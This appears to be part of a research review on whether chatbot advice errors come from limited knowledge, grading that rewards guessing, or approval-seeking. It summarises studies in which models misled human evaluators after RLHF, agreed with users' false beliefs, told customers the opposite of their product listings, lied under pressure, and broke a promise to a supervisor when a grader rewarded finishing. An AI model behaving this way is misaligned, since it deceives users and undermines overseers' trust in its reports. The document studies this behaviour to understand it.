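In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. The study measured regret about what people had told the AI, not regret about taking its advice. People's views of the AI's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether the AI had personal information about them. A rating on the fifth day may therefore differ from one on the first even if the answers are equally good.

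### What a case report proves

Surveys of a few thousand people will usually miss rare, serious injuries. Doctors describe some of these in case reports, which are detailed accounts of individual patients. The best-known case involving a chatbot is a man who developed bromism (bromide poisoning) after consulting ChatGPT and replacing the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him.

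The case is strong evidence about the cause of his illness because bromide poisoning is unusual and a blood test can detect it. The cause of depression or insomnia might be harder to identify because each has many possible explanations.

The evidence about ChatGPT's role is weaker. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning, so he could have received a similar answer. But he might have asked about cleaning products, where swapping chloride for bromide can make sense, and applied a correct answer to his food. The evidence in Wu's case is similarly weak, because nobody has confirmed which app he used.

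A well-documented case proves that a certain kind of harm can happen and may show how. It can't show how often, because nobody knows how many people asked the same question and were unharmed, or how many were hurt without a doctor asking where they got the idea. Journals also prefer unusual cases. A hundred patients who delayed treatment for a week because a chatbot reassured them would probably produce no case reports, although together they might suffer more harm than one man with bromism.

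In the case report, the doctors knew what happened to their patient but not what ChatGPT had told him. In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues had the conversations but didn't know what happened afterwards. Case reports would be much more useful if they included the full conversation, the model and date, any rating the patient gave at the time, and what the patient did next. Patients can often supply the conversation themselves, because many assistants keep a history of past chats.

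## Do the errors come from seeking approval or from limits of ability?

Wu's herbicide plan has at least three possible explanations. The model behind the app may have lacked the information that fomesafen kills sesame. It may have had conflicting information but produced a definite plan anyway, because its training rewarded definite answers over "I don't know". Or its training may have favored complete, reassuring plans because people rate them well. The plan looks the same in each case, but the remedy is better information in the first, different grading in the second and different feedback in the third.

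### What each explanation predicts

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened and adds, "I think it was 1912." The right answer is 1911. When nobody suggests a year, the model assigns probabilities of 45% to 1910, 35% to 1911 and 20% to 1912.

A model whose only fault is limited knowledge might reply that 1910 is most likely but that it isn't sure. A model trained to guess would answer "1910" without expressing doubt. An approval-seeking model would agree with the user on 1912, the year it rated least likely. All three replies are wrong, but only "1912" contradicts what the model would have answered without the user's suggestion.

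| Evidence | Limits of ability | Rewarded guessing | Approval-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way errors lean | Toward nothing in particular | Toward definite, specific answers | Toward what the user believes or raters like |
| The same question asked neutrally | Same answer | Same answer | Sometimes a different answer |
| More training on approval | Little change in the missed-error rate, *f* | *f* rises if raters dislike "I don't know" | *f* rises but accuracy doesn't |
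| More capable models | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, still stated confidently | Errors that raters like may persist |

More than one explanation can be true of the same answer. In the example, the model could guess or give in to the user only because it didn't know the year.

### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it states. That share matters because it is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter a birthday that wasn't in the training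 text. This is a limit of ability, and it would exist even if the training text contained no mistakes.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. Declining to answer also counts as failing to match the truth, so the proof doesn't mean that models must state falsehoods.

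Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants rarely say "I don't know" when unsure because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

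Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer, and to deduct points for mistakes. If the required confidence is *c*, each mistake loses *c* / (1 − *c*) points, which is 9 points at *c* = 0.9. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it would do better to decline. At 95% it would average 0.5 points.

The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under each kind of grading, so they haven't shown how many errors the grading causes. Human raters may create the same incentive, since a rater who always prefers a definite answer to "I don't know" grades much as those nine benchmarks do.

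### Training a model on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) reports the experiment people cite most often for the approval-seeking explanation. The researchers compared small models before and after preference-based training, and had people judge both versions' answers.

In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version they were judging.

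Wen and colleagues trained the reading model, built on Llama-2-7B, in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's earlier judgments of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). For the programming model, they used passing the problem's two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval. They chose this measure after seeing that their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests.

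| Task and training reward | *f* before | *f* after | Change in approval rate | Change in evaluators' wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points | +15.6 points |
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points | +7.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points | +14.4 points |

Accuracy barely changed. The last two columns assume it didn't change at all and show how approvals of correct and wrong answers changed. In programming, the share of all programs that were wrong but approved rose by about 14 points, while the share that were correct and approved stayed the same. In reading with public votes, about 8 of the 9 additional points of approval went to wrong answers. With the other reading reward, evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones.

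The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. The reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators relied on tests. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

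Wen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train versions of the models with a reward for correctness. Accuracy rose, and *f* increased much less than with the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Bugs in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) first tried to build on this work. They reproduced the reading model's training with public votes and noticed that the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They then found two major problems in the code.

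The reward model scored an answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument, without access to the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but it could not check whether the argument was correct or whether its quotations were real.

The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model in training received only the beginning of passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. Training under those conditions can make a model more persuasive but not more accurate.

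The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with public votes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

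This result is strong evidence that the missing text kept the original model from becoming more accurate. It is weaker evidence about whether the model misleads people, because Chandna and colleagues used no human evaluators and so did not measure *f*, and a model with 72% accuracy could still be very convincing when it is wrong.

They also say that the missing text entirely explains the "reward hacking" in the original training, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. Another of their runs doesn't fit this claim. When they removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall, so changing the model or the prompts was enough to stop the decline. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, whereas Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

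Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text of the story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never explained these choices. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, but a reader could easily miss this.

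The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the cut-off passages. Real raters often judge answers without the source they would need, as Wu did, so a reward model that can't verify facts is realistic. But a developer has no reason to hide the source from the model it is training. The experiment severely limited the model's ability by hiding the source and then rewarded persuasion, so its reading results can't show how rewarding approval would affect a model that could find the answer.

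The programming result has been weakened less, since most of the problem descriptions were complete and nobody has rerun the experiment without the bugs. But it comes from ten evaluators, one small model and a reward based on two easy tests. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They point out that this has already happened in real products trained on *users'* feedback, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers pay people to rate answers.

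### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy*, which in this research usually means agreeing with a user's false belief, is an easier form of approval-seeking to test. Researchers can ask a question neutrally, ask it again with a mistaken opinion added, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the error.

The best-known early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They analysed preference data published by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Those data came from much older assistants. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, but that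 was the study's worst result and doesn't describe typical behavior.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can amplify a small preference for agreement. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

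Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that agreeing answers earn 1 more unit of reward than corrections. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model then agrees 54% of the time. If corrections earn 1 unit more instead, agreement falls to 14%. But if the model knows the subject well and agrees only 1% of the time before training, an extra unit of reward for agreeing raises that to just 2.7%.

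By this theory, pressure for approval does the most damage where the model is unsure. Better knowledge would therefore reduce sycophancy even if raters' preferences stayed the same, so approval-seeking may still be one cause of the errors even if they become less common as models improve.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a user's mistake and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, increasing the number of answers made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

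On most of the questions, pursuing reward made the model more truthful. Overall, though, a model that had been through RLHF was more sycophantic than it had been before. The researchers generated the scored answers by instructing the model to agree with the user or correct them, so the 30% to 40% may not hold for answers a model gives without such instructions.

They also suggest, but did not test, that people prefer agreement more strongly when they rate answers to their own questions, because an independent rater may not share the asker's mistake. If they are right, users' thumbs-up clicks are a riskier training signal than paid raters' choices. This would also fit OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

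Preference-based training can also reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and similar methods made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Answers that contradict what the model has in front of it

The most direct evidence for approval-seeking would be a model that has the right information but states the opposite. *Machine Bullshit* looks for this in the artificial shop that Liang and colleagues used for their hindsight experiment. The researchers varied the information in the assistant's product listing about the feature a customer wanted, then checked what the assistant told the customer. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

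| What the listing told the assistant | Before training on immediate approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the bottom row, the assistant had the correct information but told customers the opposite about two-thirds of the time. To check whether training had damaged its ability to read the listing, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products. Its answers followed the listings much more closely than its claims to customers did, so limited ability is a poor explanation for this result.

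The odds of a false claim rose about 16-fold when the listing ruled the feature out and about 21-fold when the listing didn't mention it. As in the theory of Shapira and colleagues, the effect of approval was larger when information was missing. But these figures, like the earlier results from this shop, don't apply to commercial assistants.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested more broadly whether models contradict themselves. They defined a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward another. They then pressured the model to state something false and compared its statement with its belief. *Accuracy* is how often the belief matches the truth, and a *lie* is a statement that contradicts the belief. By these definitions, a model that sincerely gives a wrong date is inaccurate but honest.

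The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. Under pressure, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60). If all false statements came from a lack of knowledge, honesty should have improved along with accuracy.

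The lie rates are weak evidence about ordinary advice because the prompts are so different from ordinary questions. According to the summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some prompts instruct the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods or to produce disinformation. Others include hidden instructions that give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story. A model that follows such instructions is obeying the person who wrote them, which is different from telling the reader what they want to hear. The benchmark also leaves out lies of omission, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

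Words such as "belief" and "lie" can also make the evidence sound stronger than it is. In both studies, a model's "belief" is its answer to a differently worded question. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies describing models in such human terms can't yet support critical safety decisions. Fluri, a co-author, also helped find the bugs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

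### Siding with the grader

A model that has learned to pursue approval should behave differently when its information about what earns approval changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of the model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

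The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that an automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task and had it promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the task.

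| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two late copies had the same abilities, so a lack of skill can't explain the 78-point gap. A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

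The researchers tested whether the later version had simply absorbed the documents better, which should have affected its choices in every pairing of the parties. They set the grader, users, company leaders and European law against one another in pairs, on harmless questions of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

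This is good evidence that training can teach a model to act on what it has learned about its grader, but it bears only indirectly on ordinary advice. The experiment's grader was a program that scores code, and if such a program checks correctly, a model has to give correct answers to score well. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. They suggest, but did not test, that a chat model might be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversations, which would matter for medical or financial advice. The versions of o3 they used also had no safety training, so they differed from the one the public used.

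Their method also had trouble with the case most relevant to advice, a model trained to please users. To validate the method, they trained three other models, one to please the grader, one the company's leaders and one users, and checked whether it could identify whom each was trained to please. It worked for the first two, but on three of the four tests it showed the third leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers think the training hadn't fully worked on that model. Until someone trains a better one, a low score for pleasing users would be hard to interpret.

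### Why an audit cannot decide

Counting wrong answers in an audit doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because each predicts wrong answers. In the audit by Draelos and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted a parent's word that a child had swallowed a penny. It may not have known that button batteries look like coins. It may have known this but given the most likely answer without mentioning that the object could be a battery. Or its training may have favored taking users at their word. The physicians would have marked the answer "unsafe" in every case.

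Comparing audits of older and newer models doesn't settle the question either, because developers change a model's knowledge, grading and preference training at the same time. Adding readers' ratings to the comparison could even point to the wrong explanation. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, which readers approve 20% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they approve 80% of the time. Readers then miss 50% of its errors. A more capable model makes only 10 of the obvious errors and 40 of the subtle ones, so readers miss 68% of its errors. The rate rises by 18 points, as much as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, only because the obvious errors were the easiest to eliminate.

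Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating *f* only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. A test that could separate the explanations would keep that feature and add several others:

1. Start with a model that has not yet had preference-based training, and keep an unchanged copy.
2. Train one copy on raters' approval, one on checked correctness, and one on checked correctness with points deducted for mistakes but not for "I don't know". Give all of them the full question and any sources.
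3. Put the same ordinary questions to every copy, once neutrally and once with a user's mistaken opinion added.
4. Have readers rate the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and have experts mark the same answers for false statements and omissions.
5. Compare *f* on questions that both copies in a pair got wrong, and *t* on questions that both got right.

If approval-seeking is the main cause, the copy trained on approval should have a higher *f* than the unchanged copy without being more accurate, and it should switch to the user's mistaken answer more often. If guessing is the main cause, the copy that loses points for mistakes should make far fewer confident errors than the one trained on correctness alone. If ability is the main cause, the copies should mostly fail on the same questions, give similar answers, and have a similar *f*.

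No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a commercial assistant. Outsiders usually can't run one because they don't have the earlier versions of the model, although OpenAI's work with Højmark and colleagues shows that a developer can share them. The comparison would also be expensive, because detecting a rise in *f* from 50% to 60% would take about 390 wrong answers from each copy. If the assistant errs 5% of the time, experts would have to check about 7,800 answers per copy, and more if only questions that both copies got wrong count.
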